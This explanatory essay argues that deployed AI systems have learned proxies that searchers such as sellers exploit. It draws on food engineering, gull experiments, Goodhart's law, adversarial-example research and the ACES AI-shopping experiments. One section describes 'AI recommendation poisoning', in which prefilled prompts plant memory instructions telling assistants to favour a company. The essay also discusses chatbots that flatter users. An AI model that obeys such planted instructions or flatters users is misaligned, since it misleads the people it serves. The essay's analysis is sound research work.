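# Deployed AI systems as targets of search for exploitable inputs

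## What is a learned proxy, and why compare AI systems with human appetites?

Developers train a modern AI system by running a very large number of examples through it and adjusting it a little each time so that its outputs score better. The *target* is what they want the system to respond to, such as product quality for a shopping assistant or sound science for a program that reviews scientific papers. But the examples also contain cues that accompany the target but are distinct from it, such as a confident tone or a long list of references. Sometimes the system comes to respond to one of these cues instead of the target. The cue is then a *learned proxy*, and as long as cue and target occur together, the system behaves as its developers hoped.

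After release, the developers no longer choose the inputs. Sellers write the product pages that the shopping assistant reads, authors write the papers that the reviewing program scores, and both gain from a favourable answer. Some will try many versions and keep the one that gets the best response. Food companies have done much the same with human appetites for decades, and evolution shaped those appetites in a way that resembles training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this comparison in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

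### A taste for sweetness

Most newborn mammals, including humans, like sweetness. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025) notes that they suck harder and make pleased faces when they taste it. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (2006) gives the usual explanation, that sweetness signaled safe energy because sugar carries calories and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. Food was often scarce, and an ancestor with a strong taste for ripe fruit ate it on the spot. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) points out that this was useful when food would not keep or somebody else might eat it first.

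Natural selection gave people a taste for certain foods, though an understanding of food would have served them better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this happened because the taste was far easier to evolve. For early humans to want nutrition as such, selection would have had to produce genes that built a concept of health, genes that supplied knowledge of which flavours go with healthy food, and genes that connected this knowledge to appetite. Connecting pleasure to the taste of sugar took much less, and in that environment it led to roughly the same meals. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored visible leaks that people had made silent.

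For human appetites, "target" means whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, since natural selection has no goals of its own. In that sense, nutrition was the target and sweetness was the proxy. Modern chemistry can separate the two completely. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* (2025) describes how calorie-free sweeteners provide the sweet signal without the energy it used to predict.

A herring gull chick pecks at its parent's bill, which has a red spot on it, and this prompts the parent to regurgitate food. In tests published in 1950, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck offered newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which barely looked like a gull. Biologists call this a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial input that triggers a response more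 strongly than the natural input the response evolved for.

Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on this result, but Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks*, repeated the comparison with a closely related species. In one run, 31 incubator-hatched chicks gave the rod 21.7 pecks per half-minute and a card model of an adult's head 17.1. In another, 22 chicks pecked twice as often at the rod as at the head (20.9 against 10.4). In a third, also with 22 chicks, the difference was not significant (22.0 against 20.1). Five of the six models in that run had at least three of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suspects that they excited the chicks into pecking hard at everything. The effect is real, but its size depends a good deal on what else the chicks have just seen.

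The white rings matter most. When Ross-Smith added the rod's features to the model head one at a time, white stripes alone raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1, while extra length or thinness did almost nothing. No species of gull has white stripes on its bill, and no one has established why they work. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from below, but Ross-Smith's chicks pecked no more at a model of that view than at a head in profile. The experimenters found the stripes by trying things out, and reasoning from what a parent gull looks like would not have suggested them.

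Food companies have searched for preferred recipes on a larger scale. Howard Moskowitz, a food scientist and market researcher, told Retro Report that he gave people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asked how sweet each one was and how much they liked it. The mixture people like most is called the "bliss point". Gull chicks' pecking also peaked at an intermediate stimulus, a rod 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick. *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) reports that Cadbury Schweppes's search for a cherry and vanilla Dr Pepper took 61 formulas and 3,904 tastings. Thirty of the formulas were for the diet drink, whose sweetness no longer signals calories. According to *Shared Concerns and Opportunity for Joint Action in Creating a Food Environment* (2018), the industry has also studied how much sweetness children prefer in breakfast foods and has turned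 to less filling products, including drinks. *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* (Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt, 2026) goes further and treats many processed foods as addictive products, with doses of refined carbohydrate and fat that manufacturers tune much as cigarette makers tuned nicotine. It is a conceptual analysis, and researchers still dispute whether food can be addictive in that sense. The comparison with AI needs only the smaller claim that firms chose recipes by how much people liked them, regardless of the effect on nutrition.

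Ethylene glycol, the main ingredient in antifreeze, is sweet and poisonous, and *The Human Sweet Tooth* links it to a large proportion of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. It is a case of *chance novelty*, an unfamiliar input that arises because the world changes and not because anyone selected it for its effect. The soft drink, by contrast, came out of a *proxy-exploiting search*, which means trying many inputs and keeping those that raise the response without improving the target. Both are *off-distribution*, the machine-learning term for inputs unlike those that a system met in training. Yudkowsky used this vocabulary for food in his 2007 essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, where he calls the taste of a candy bar "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset" (quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli* page).

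The two kinds of novelty differ in whether anyone then tries to make them more appealing. Antifreeze gets no tastier after a dog drinks it, but a company whose drink sells well has the money and the motive to look for a better one.

### How training can settle on the wrong rule

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, starts out as a huge collection of numbers called weights, which together turn a stretch of text into a guess about the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The first guesses are random. Developers feed in text, compare each guess with the word that really follows, and use a procedure called gradient descent to change every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which has required it to learn a great deal about the world. It has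 no particular tendency yet to answer questions well.

That tendency comes from ratings. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark which one they prefer. Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers usually train another model to predict these preferences, which can then score millions more answers without anyone reading them. Gradient descent then adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now also use other sources of scores, such as automatic checks on whether code runs. In each case the procedure strengthens whatever raised the score, and nobody writes a definition of a good answer into the weights.

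A model might end up following the rule "write what helps the user" or the rule "write what pleases the user". If a user asks for help with a broken spreadsheet, an answer that fixes the formula both helps and pleases the user, so both rules and a rater would favour it over one that doesn't. The same holds for a request for a train route or a recipe without eggs. Over thousands of comparisons like these, a model would pick the same answers and get the same scores whichever rule it followed.

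Let H(a) be how much an answer *a* helps and P(a) how much it pleases. Suppose that for every pair of answers *a* and *b* in the training data, H(a) > H(b) exactly when P(a) > P(b). The ratings then perfectly fit both the rule "prefer the more helpful answer" and the rule "prefer the more pleasing answer". Gradient descent acts only on scores, so which rule the model learns depends on other things, such as which is easier to build out of what it has already learned. Now suppose a user who has put their savings into a business plan sends it in, and the plan has a fatal flaw. The answer that points out the flaw is higher on H, and the answer that praises the plan is higher on P. No pair of this type occurred in training, so the ratings don't determine what the model will do.

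Real ratings are messier, and this tends to favour the wrong rule. Some training pairs will separate helping from pleasing, but a rater who misses the flaw in the plan, or who dislikes bad news, will mark the flattering answer as the better one. Developers can counteract this by having experts check the answers, at least in the situations they think to include. A model can also learn a mixture, in which it mostly tries to help but leans somewhat toward pleasing. Human eating is a similar mixture, since what people know about nutrition sometimes overrules their cravings. A mixture is still open to search, because a searcher only has to change the part of the response that follows the proxy.

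Yudkowsky and Soares give two separate reasons to expect learned proxies in AI systems, and the comparison with evolution supports one better than the other. The first is that gradient descent, like natural selection, tends to settle on whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away. They think this is likely part of why recent chatbots flatter their users, seemingly from something like a basic impulse, as squirrels have an impulse to hoard nuts. The comparison is weakest here. Human ancestors had to eat long before any of them could think about nutrition, whereas a language model has read a great deal about honesty, medicine and flattery before it is trained on any ratings. Training on ratings can therefore build on a concept of helping someone that the model already has.

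Their other reason, that the data are ambiguous, survives this objection, because the concept of pleasing someone is also available and the ratings fit both concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares also assert that today's models are in practice learning to earn the thumbs-up. This is a claim about what goes on inside the models, and flattery in conversation is only indirect evidence for it.

### From appetites to deployed systems

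The book that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote is about superhuman AI, whose default outcome, they argue, is that people lose control of it, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains. There the danger lies in what a very capable system would do in pursuit of its own odd proxies. The junk-food comparison also supports a more modest argument, which applies to systems already in use and needs no superhuman ability on anyone's part:

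1. Training leaves an AI system with learned proxies.
2. Deployed systems attract many *searchers* with something to gain. A searcher is any person, firm or AI system that carries out a proxy-exploiting search, knowingly or not.
3. Search finds the inputs on which proxy and target part more reliably than chance novelty does.
4. Developers cannot close these gaps as fast as searchers find them.

Therefore a system's behaviour in testing overstates how well it will behave in use.

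Because of the words "knowingly or not", the second premise also covers people who don't realize they are searching. A seller who copies the phrasing of product pages that an AI assistant seems to recommend is searching, even if the seller has never heard of a learned proxy and believes every word on the page. Similarly, a soft-drink company can search for appealing recipes without a theory of taste receptors. The process requires only varied inputs, a visible response, and people who repeat what worked. Searching should therefore be most common where an AI system's answer can make someone money or affect their career, and where trying again takes little time, effort or money.

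If the third premise holds, the flaw biases the test results. Before release, developers test a system on inputs that they collected or thought up, and perhaps on a sample of ordinary requests. These tests measure how the system handles familiar inputs and some that are new by chance. They would give a fair picture of later use, even if the system had learned a proxy, as long as searchers did no better than chance at finding the gaps. If searchers do better, the inputs that arrive after release are systematically worse than the tested ones, by a margin that depends on how many attempts the searchers make and how closely the proxy tracks the target.

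Optimists reject the fourth premise. They can grant that AI systems have learned proxies, and that sellers and others will search for them and succeed, and still deny the conclusion, because nobody was there to repair the human sweet tooth. Natural selection, which works through births and deaths, was much too slow to keep up with food chemistry. But when somebody finds an *exploit*, meaning an input or class of inputs that such a search has shown to work, an AI developer can notice it and issue a *patch*, which may be a filter, an instruction or a round of retraining. With a *hosted model*, one that runs on the developer's own servers, the patch reaches every user at once. Copies of an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone may download and keep, stay as they are until their owners replace them.

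## Why would search push an AI further than chance novelty does?

The third premise, that search finds the gaps between proxy and target more reliably than chance novelty does, is a case of an older observation. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

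- Regressional: an inexact measure is partly noise, so whoever picks the highest value also picks a lucky error.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds over the ordinary range can fail outside it. A wind gauge that reads too low in very strong winds is a poor guide to storm damage.
- Causal: changing the measure need not change the thing it measures. A teacher who raises a pupil's marks by hand hasn't taught the pupil anything.
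- Adversarial: somebody with other goals responds to the measure. In the (possibly invented) story of the cobra bounty in colonial India, people bred cobras so that they could hand in dead ones.

In an AI system, the learned proxy is the measure to which Goodhart's law applies. Regressional and extremal failures can occur without anyone searching for them. A searcher adds the adversarial effect, usually by making regressional, extremal or causal failures worse.

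### One seller and a thousand rewrites

Suppose an AI shopping assistant gives each product listing a score S = Q + E, where Q is the product's quality and E is the error, meaning the effect of everything else about the listing, such as confident phrasing. Among ordinary listings, suppose Q and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add, so S has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

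The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 natural listings scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Q and E vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the winning product has a quality of about 2.3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows more generally that, for errors of this kind, the expected quality at a score s is s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)). Here the score overstates the quality by a factor of two, which is the regressional effect, but the assistant still finds a product better than about 99% of the others.

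Suppose a seller has an average product and an average listing, so that Q and E are both 0. The seller writes 1,000 versions of the listing without changing the product, and keeps the version that scores highest. Only E differs between the versions, so the score rises by about 3.2 while the quality stays the same. Natural listings that score 3.2 have an average quality of about 1.6, which is better than roughly 95% of products. A shopper who relies on how the score behaved in testing will expect a product about that good and receive an average one.

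Chance novelty gives each listing a single draw of E, which is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, whereas a searcher can try many rewrites and keep the best. The gain grows slowly with the number of tries, from about 2.5 with 100 rewrites to about 3.2 with 1,000 and about 4.9 with a million.

The harm in this model comes from sellers who search harder than their competitors. If all 1,000 sellers wrote 1,000 versions each, most would gain between 2.9 and 3.6, and these gains would nearly cancel out. The ranking would follow quality more closely than it did before anyone searched, and the winner's quality would be about 3. But a fixed threshold, such as the pass mark of a program that reviews papers, would still fail, because everybody's score would rise by about the same amount.

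There is some evidence that bell curves, a convenient assumption, describe selection by a learned score fairly well. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large language model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict its preferences, using up to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and measured how much the large model's rating improved. The improvement grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the answering model would ordinarily write. This formula fitted with an R² of 97% to 99%. Aouad and colleagues note that one would expect the same formula if someone used noisy comparisons to pick among independent normal draws.

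K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more common an answer is after selection than before. For picking the best of n answers, Gao and colleagues use the formula K = log n − (n − 1)/n. With 1,000 tries, K is 5.9, so the selected answers are typically about 370 times as common as before (e to the power 5.9). The same arithmetic applies to the seller's 1,000 rewrites. Although each version could have turned up naturally, the seller has still moved the listings the assistant sees far from the ordinary mix.

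In Aouad and colleagues' formula, real improvement stops once K passes roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Picking the best of n tries gives a K of about log n − 1, so the number of tries that still bring real improvement can grow at most in proportion to M. Beyond that, selecting from more tries mainly picks out the scoring model's mistakes.

Stronger selection can even reduce quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, which also used a large model as the judge, the judge's rating of the selected answers first rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. Their fitted curve for best-of-n selection is d(α − βd), where d is √K and α and β are constants that depend on the scoring model. They chose this form from data on up to 1,000 tries, then checked that it held for up to 60,000. The regressional effect alone can't produce a decline, because under it quality always rises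 with the score. So either the errors did not behave like E, or another of Manheim and Garrabrant's effects was at work. These experiments concern developers who select their own model's answers. A seller who changes only the wording would not get even the initial rise.

A search can also lower quality when appearance and quality compete for the same budget. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, x and y, whose total x + y is what matters, and a budget that keeps 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. Maximizing x alone gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point is x = y = 3, but raises it slightly, from 4, if the starting point is x = y = 2. Neth argues that maximizing a proxy does harm only under certain conditions, one of which is that the starting point has enough value to lose.

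### What feedback adds

The seller in the example tried random rewrites and learned nothing from one to the next. Most searchers can do better, because they can use the system's response to each attempt to help choose the next one.

Suppose that a failure requires 20 independent features, each present in half of ordinary inputs. An ordinary input then has all 20 with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so blind sampling needs about a million tries. After 1,000 tries, the chance of having found the failure is about one in a thousand. A searcher who sees a score that rises with every correct feature can start from any input, change one feature at a time, and keep only the changes that raise the score. This takes about 20 tries. With 40 features, blind sampling would need about a trillion tries and the searcher about 40.

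Ross-Smith's one-at-a-time test of the red rod's features on gull chicks had this structure.

The gain depends on two conditions. First, the system's output has to show partial progress, as a numerical score or a position in a ranking does. If the output is only yes or no, and yes requires all 20 features, the searcher does no better than chance. Second, the features have to work separately. If the tenth feature lowers the score until the eleventh is present, a searcher who makes one change at a time will discard it. Real systems fall between these extremes, and a searcher who sees a noisy score can repeat each test and average the results.

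Feedback also makes search harder to train against. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that any method of generating inputs without reference to the system amounts to a fixed distribution. The developer can collect samples from it and train on them. Chance novelty is like this, at least while the world changes slowly. If the method depends on the system's responses, there is no fixed distribution to learn, because retraining changes those responses and the searcher moves on to different inputs.

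### Rare failures in a large deployment

A large volume of requests will also turn up failures, even if nobody is searching for them. If a failure occurs with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of including a failure, while a deployment with a million requests has about a 63% chance. With ten million requests, a failure is nearly certain. Developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of requests, while popular models process billions a day.

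Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these failures from small tests. If different requests have different probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and most of it often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities. Their method estimates how high the highest ones will be:

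1. For each test request, estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording a single answer as a pass or a fail.
2. Convert each probability p into −log(−log p) and keep the ten highest values.
3. Plot the logarithm of the fraction of requests above each value. If the extremes follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard pattern for the largest of many values, the points lie close to a straight line.
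4. Extend the line to the one-in-100,000 request that the test was too small to contain.

The researchers applied their forecasting method to requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test values. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast as a warning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

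However, Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. The people in their misuse scenario ask many questions but do not adjust the next question based on the last answer, although Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may. Their forecast is therefore a good estimate of the effect of volume alone, but it does not account for a seller who keeps the best of 1,000 rewrites.

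The independence assumption also fails, because someone who finds a request that works can send it again or share it. A failure that once occurred in one of every million requests may make up a noticeable share of traffic within days. *A Research Agenda* (2019) treats attacks with correlated inputs as a separate problem from distribution shift, and recommends models that change each time they run, so that an input that worked once might not work again.

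### Random changes and chosen changes

Chance and search can also be compared by how much each has to change an input before the system gets it wrong. Researchers worked this out in 2015 and 2016 for image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. These systems are now old, but the mathematics shows where the advantage of search comes from.

An image with d pixel values is a point x in a space with d dimensions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get f(x) = w·x + b, and picks one of two labels according to the sign. If an image with f(x) > 0 is moved a distance t in the direction of a unit vector v, f changes by t(w·v).

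The most damaging direction v points exactly opposite to w, so w·v = −‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The label then flips at a distance t = f(x)/‖w‖.

For a random direction, w·v is much smaller. The squares of v's d components add up to 1, and no direction is special, so the component of v along w is typically only about 1/√d in size. This makes w·v about ‖w‖/√d in size, with either sign, so the label typically flips at a distance of about √d × f(x)/‖w‖, along v or directly opposite to it.

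For an input with d values, the worst-case change is thus about √d times smaller than a random one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is nearly 400. A random change raises some contributions to the sum and lowers others, so they mostly cancel, whereas a chosen change pushes every contribution the same way. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses a more cautious measure of robustness to random noise: the size at which only 1% of random changes flip the label. Even by that measure, a linear classifier with 2,500 input values tolerated at least 15 times more random noise than worst-case noise.

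Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √d result for linear classifiers, up to constant factors and with high probability, and extended it to classifiers whose boundary between labels curves only slightly. They also found that a searcher who can vary only m randomly chosen directions out of d needs a change about √(d/m) times the worst-case one. A searcher who controls 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about 10 times as large. On four neural networks, the measured averages were within 10% of this prediction, even when the searcher controlled 1% of the directions.

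Outside the laboratory, attackers usually have only partial control. A seller controls one listing among many and can't rewrite the shopping assistant's instructions or the competitors' pages. The √(d/m) result suggests that this limits an attacker less than one might expect. The number itself doesn't apply to text, because words change in discrete steps and no one can make a sentence 0.1% more confident. But the reason for the result should still apply, which is that a system that adds up many weak cues is vulnerable to someone who can push them all in the same direction.

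Changes found by search also affect people more than random changes do. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo searched for small changes to photographs that would alter the label given by hardened image classifiers. The changes had a length of at most 30, on a scale where two typical photographs differ by about 130. They also altered what people reported seeing when shown the photographs for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same length had no effect on people.

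### Rare failures can be close by

A searcher sometimes pushes the system far from its training data, just as Tinbergen's red rod looked little like a gull. But a failure can also be extremely rare and still lie close to inputs that the system handles perfectly, as an experiment with two spheres shows.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on an artificial task in 500 dimensions. The network had to identify which of two spheres with the same centre a point lay on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

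The researchers then searched for errors. Starting from a random point, they repeatedly moved it in the direction that most increased the network's error, returning it to its own sphere after each step. Every input they tried was therefore a legitimate member of its class, as likely to come up as any other point. The search still found errors, which on the inner sphere lay an average of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

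A second network helps explain how this is possible. It multiplies the square of each coordinate (after a rotation) by a coefficient and adds up the results, and it is perfectly accurate if and only if all 500 coefficients lie in a certain range. After training on a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its coefficients were out of range. On a typical point, the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small offset each other, but a searcher looks for a point where they don't. Gilmer and colleagues also calculate that, with 2,000 dimensions, a simple network of this type could ignore 62% of the input and still have an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴, because the sum of the squares of the coordinates it does use is an almost perfect proxy for the radius on ordinary inputs.

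These failures were off-distribution only in the weak sense that none had turned up in the test. The third premise claims that search reliably finds failures, wherever they are. It doesn't require the failing inputs to look strange. A filter that blocks strange-looking inputs would have stopped the red rod but let through every error on the spheres.

Real data may differ from the spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that natural images occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. If so, many directions lead off the surface, and a classifier that works well on it can be wrong just beside it, on inputs close to the training data. The spheres show that search can succeed even when a searcher has to stay on the surface, a limit that real searchers seldom face.

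Chance novelty can also do a great deal of damage. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, report an image classifier whose accuracy fell from 57% on noisy pictures to 10% on the same pictures after ordinary file compression, a change people can barely see. No one had chosen the compression to fool the classifier. A single chance change like this can do as much damage as one found by search, but nobody then tries a thousand compression settings and keeps the worst.

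### Are exploits just ordinary errors?

Many of these results concern *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a system fail. Ford and colleagues argue that such inputs are what one should expect from a classifier that makes some mistakes on noisy images.

Their argument uses the same geometry as the linear classifier. Suppose such a classifier misclassifies 1% of images with a certain level of random noise. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour image, that noise moves the image a distance of about 5.54. The formula then puts the nearest error about 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. When Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of real image classifiers, most were roughly as close as this calculation predicts. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues proved for the spheres that any model with a small but fixed error rate must have errors close to most points.

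If this is correct, it explains why exploits exist and makes the third premise more plausible. Noise and search both lead to the same region of errors. Noise that moves an image a distance of 5.54 lands there one time in a hundred, while a searcher gets there on almost every attempt after moving the image only 0.23. Test error measures the size of the region but is a poor guide to how easily someone can find it.

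By this argument, reducing ordinary errors should also push exploits further away, but only slowly. With the same formula, cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million moves the nearest error only from 0.23 to about 0.48. *The Goodhart Game* (John_Maxwell, 2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with two classifiers, one 99% accurate and the other 99.9%, whose mistakes are unrelated. Somebody who looks for inputs on which they disagree will catch the weaker one in a mistake about 10 times out of 11. On this view, fully solving the problem would mean getting every answer right.

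It is less clear how far the geometry explains failures on real data. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images but lay at an average distance of 6.59. A network they trained made errors on only 0.7% of images, yet the nearest error was 1.3 away. So real classifiers are more fragile than their error rates require, and better training could make them less so. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the geometry of spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

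John_Maxwell objects to the comparison with Goodhart's law for a different reason, and considers it little more than an aid to intuition. Under Goodhart's law, he says, the AI itself picks an input to maximize something, and it may or may not misjudge that input. No adversary is searching for an input that the AI handles badly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, by contrast, count adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law.

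The objection has some force against experiments in which a researcher alters pixels until the label is wrong, because that researcher wants the error. A seller wants the highest score and doesn't care whether the assistant is mistaken. This is Goodhart's law, except that the person who maximizes the measure isn't the one who relies on it. John_Maxwell also remarks that we rarely face only two options, one of them chosen specially to deceive us. That seems true in general but much less true of a marketplace, where the options come from people who gain if the assistant picks theirs.

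Maximizing a score doesn't always lead to an error. In the listing example, the seller could change only E, the error in the score. A seller who could raise Q, the product's quality, as cheaply would do some of both, and the search would partly improve the product. The result therefore depends largely on whether it costs less to improve the product or the listing, and rewriting a listing usually costs very little.

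### Search that nobody intends

The calculations above don't require an attacker, though the adversarial-example literature mostly assumes one. An article quoted in the discussion of the LessWrong post *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* notes that testing thousands of inputs to see which get the most clicks, or earn the most money, is already a search for mistakes, even if unintentional.

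An online shop might routinely show two versions of each product page and keep the one that sells more. While the customers are people, this selects for whatever gets people to buy, including good information and misleading impressions. If AI assistants begin to do some of the buying, the same routine starts to select for whatever gets the assistants to buy, even though the shop has changed nothing. Its staff would see only that a certain phrasing now sells better, and would probably conclude that customers find it clearer.

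Intent makes a search faster. Somebody who knows that an AI system is reading the page can query it directly thousands of times a day, while a shop that waits for sales gets fewer tries and a noisier signal. In the listing example, though, having fewer tries reduced the gain surprisingly little, since 100 rewrites gained more than three-quarters as much as 1,000.

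## What have sellers found in AI systems that recommend and buy?

Many websites now have a button that offers to summarize the page with the visitor's AI assistant. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some of these buttons also work as advertisements. Clicking one opens the assistant with a request already typed in, which asks for a summary and then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Several assistants have a memory that carries facts and preferences over between conversations, so the instruction can affect answers weeks later.

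Microsoft calls this *AI recommendation poisoning*. Its security researchers checked AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields such as finance, health, law and cooking, and one sold security products. The boldest requests put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free code package and website plugins, which their makers market as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

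An assistant is usually right to rely on its memory, because the entries normally come from the user. A planted entry looks the same but doesn't reflect what the user wants. The companies count as searching for exploitable inputs even if they only copied the trick. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many recommendations they changed. It notes only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and some of the tricks no longer work on its own assistant, Copilot.

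### What moves an AI shopper

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured the effect of such influences in a mock online shop called ACES. Each page shows eight Amazon products in two rows of four. The shop covers eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. An AI model looks at a screenshot of the page, reads that the customer has no particular requirements, and picks one product to buy.

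For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, assigned tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, and varied each product's price, rating and number of reviews. Because the tags were random, tagged products were on average no better than the rest, so any extra sales came from the tag itself. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

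To separate the influences, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics. It gives each product a score

V = position + tags + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(reviews) + θ

Here "position" and "tags" are fixed amounts for the product's place on the page and for its tags, and θ covers whatever else about the product appeals to the model, such as its brand. The probability that the model picks product *j* is then

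P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V₈))

Fitting the model means finding the amounts that best match thousands of actual choices. If position made no difference, each of eight identical products would have a 12.5% chance of being chosen. With the amounts fitted to Claude Sonnet 4, a product in the bottom right corner has a 4.5% chance, and the same product in the second column of the top row has a 27% chance. All three AI models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

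The formula also converts each influence into an equivalent price change. If a change adds an amount *d* to V, the seller can multiply the price by exp(−d/a) without changing V (*a* is negative because higher prices make the models less likely to choose a product). For Claude Sonnet 4, the influence in the top row adds 1.224 and *a* is −1.623, so the price can rise by a factor of 2.13. The table shows how far a seller could raise the price, or would have to cut it, to keep the same chance of a sale.

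| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The models were less likely to choose sponsored products, but placement in the top row raised a product's chances by much more than sponsorship lowered them. With Claude Sonnet 4, a bottom-row product with a 10% chance of being chosen would have about a 25% chance if its seller bought a sponsored place in the top row. The models may have learned to treat position as a sign of quality, since the top row on real shopping sites often holds products that sell well, but ACES doesn't test where the bias comes from.

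Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The amount for the top row fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The order of the products still mattered when the models received them as a plain text list, so the bias was not specific to screenshots.

Adding that the customer was price-sensitive helped much more. The models then gave price so much weight that, by the formula above, a place in the top row made up for a price only about 11% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% higher with GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" tag lost almost all its effect on both models. A customer who states a clear priority is therefore fairly well protected, much more so than one who just asks for a good mousepad.

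These biases can also change without anyone intending it. While Allouah and colleagues were writing, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the release clearly favoured the top one. One fitness watch's market share fell by 25 percentage points and a different office lamp became the best seller, although the products had not changed.

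### One new title for a mousepad

Sellers usually can't choose their place on the page, but they write their own listings. In another ACES experiment, GPT-4.1 acted as a seller's assistant. It received a screenshot of the shop, the features of one randomly chosen product, and each competitor's share of 200 simulated purchases. It then had to reword the product's title so that AI shoppers would pick it more often, without making up features or adding irrelevant keywords. The researchers reran the same 200 purchases with the new title.

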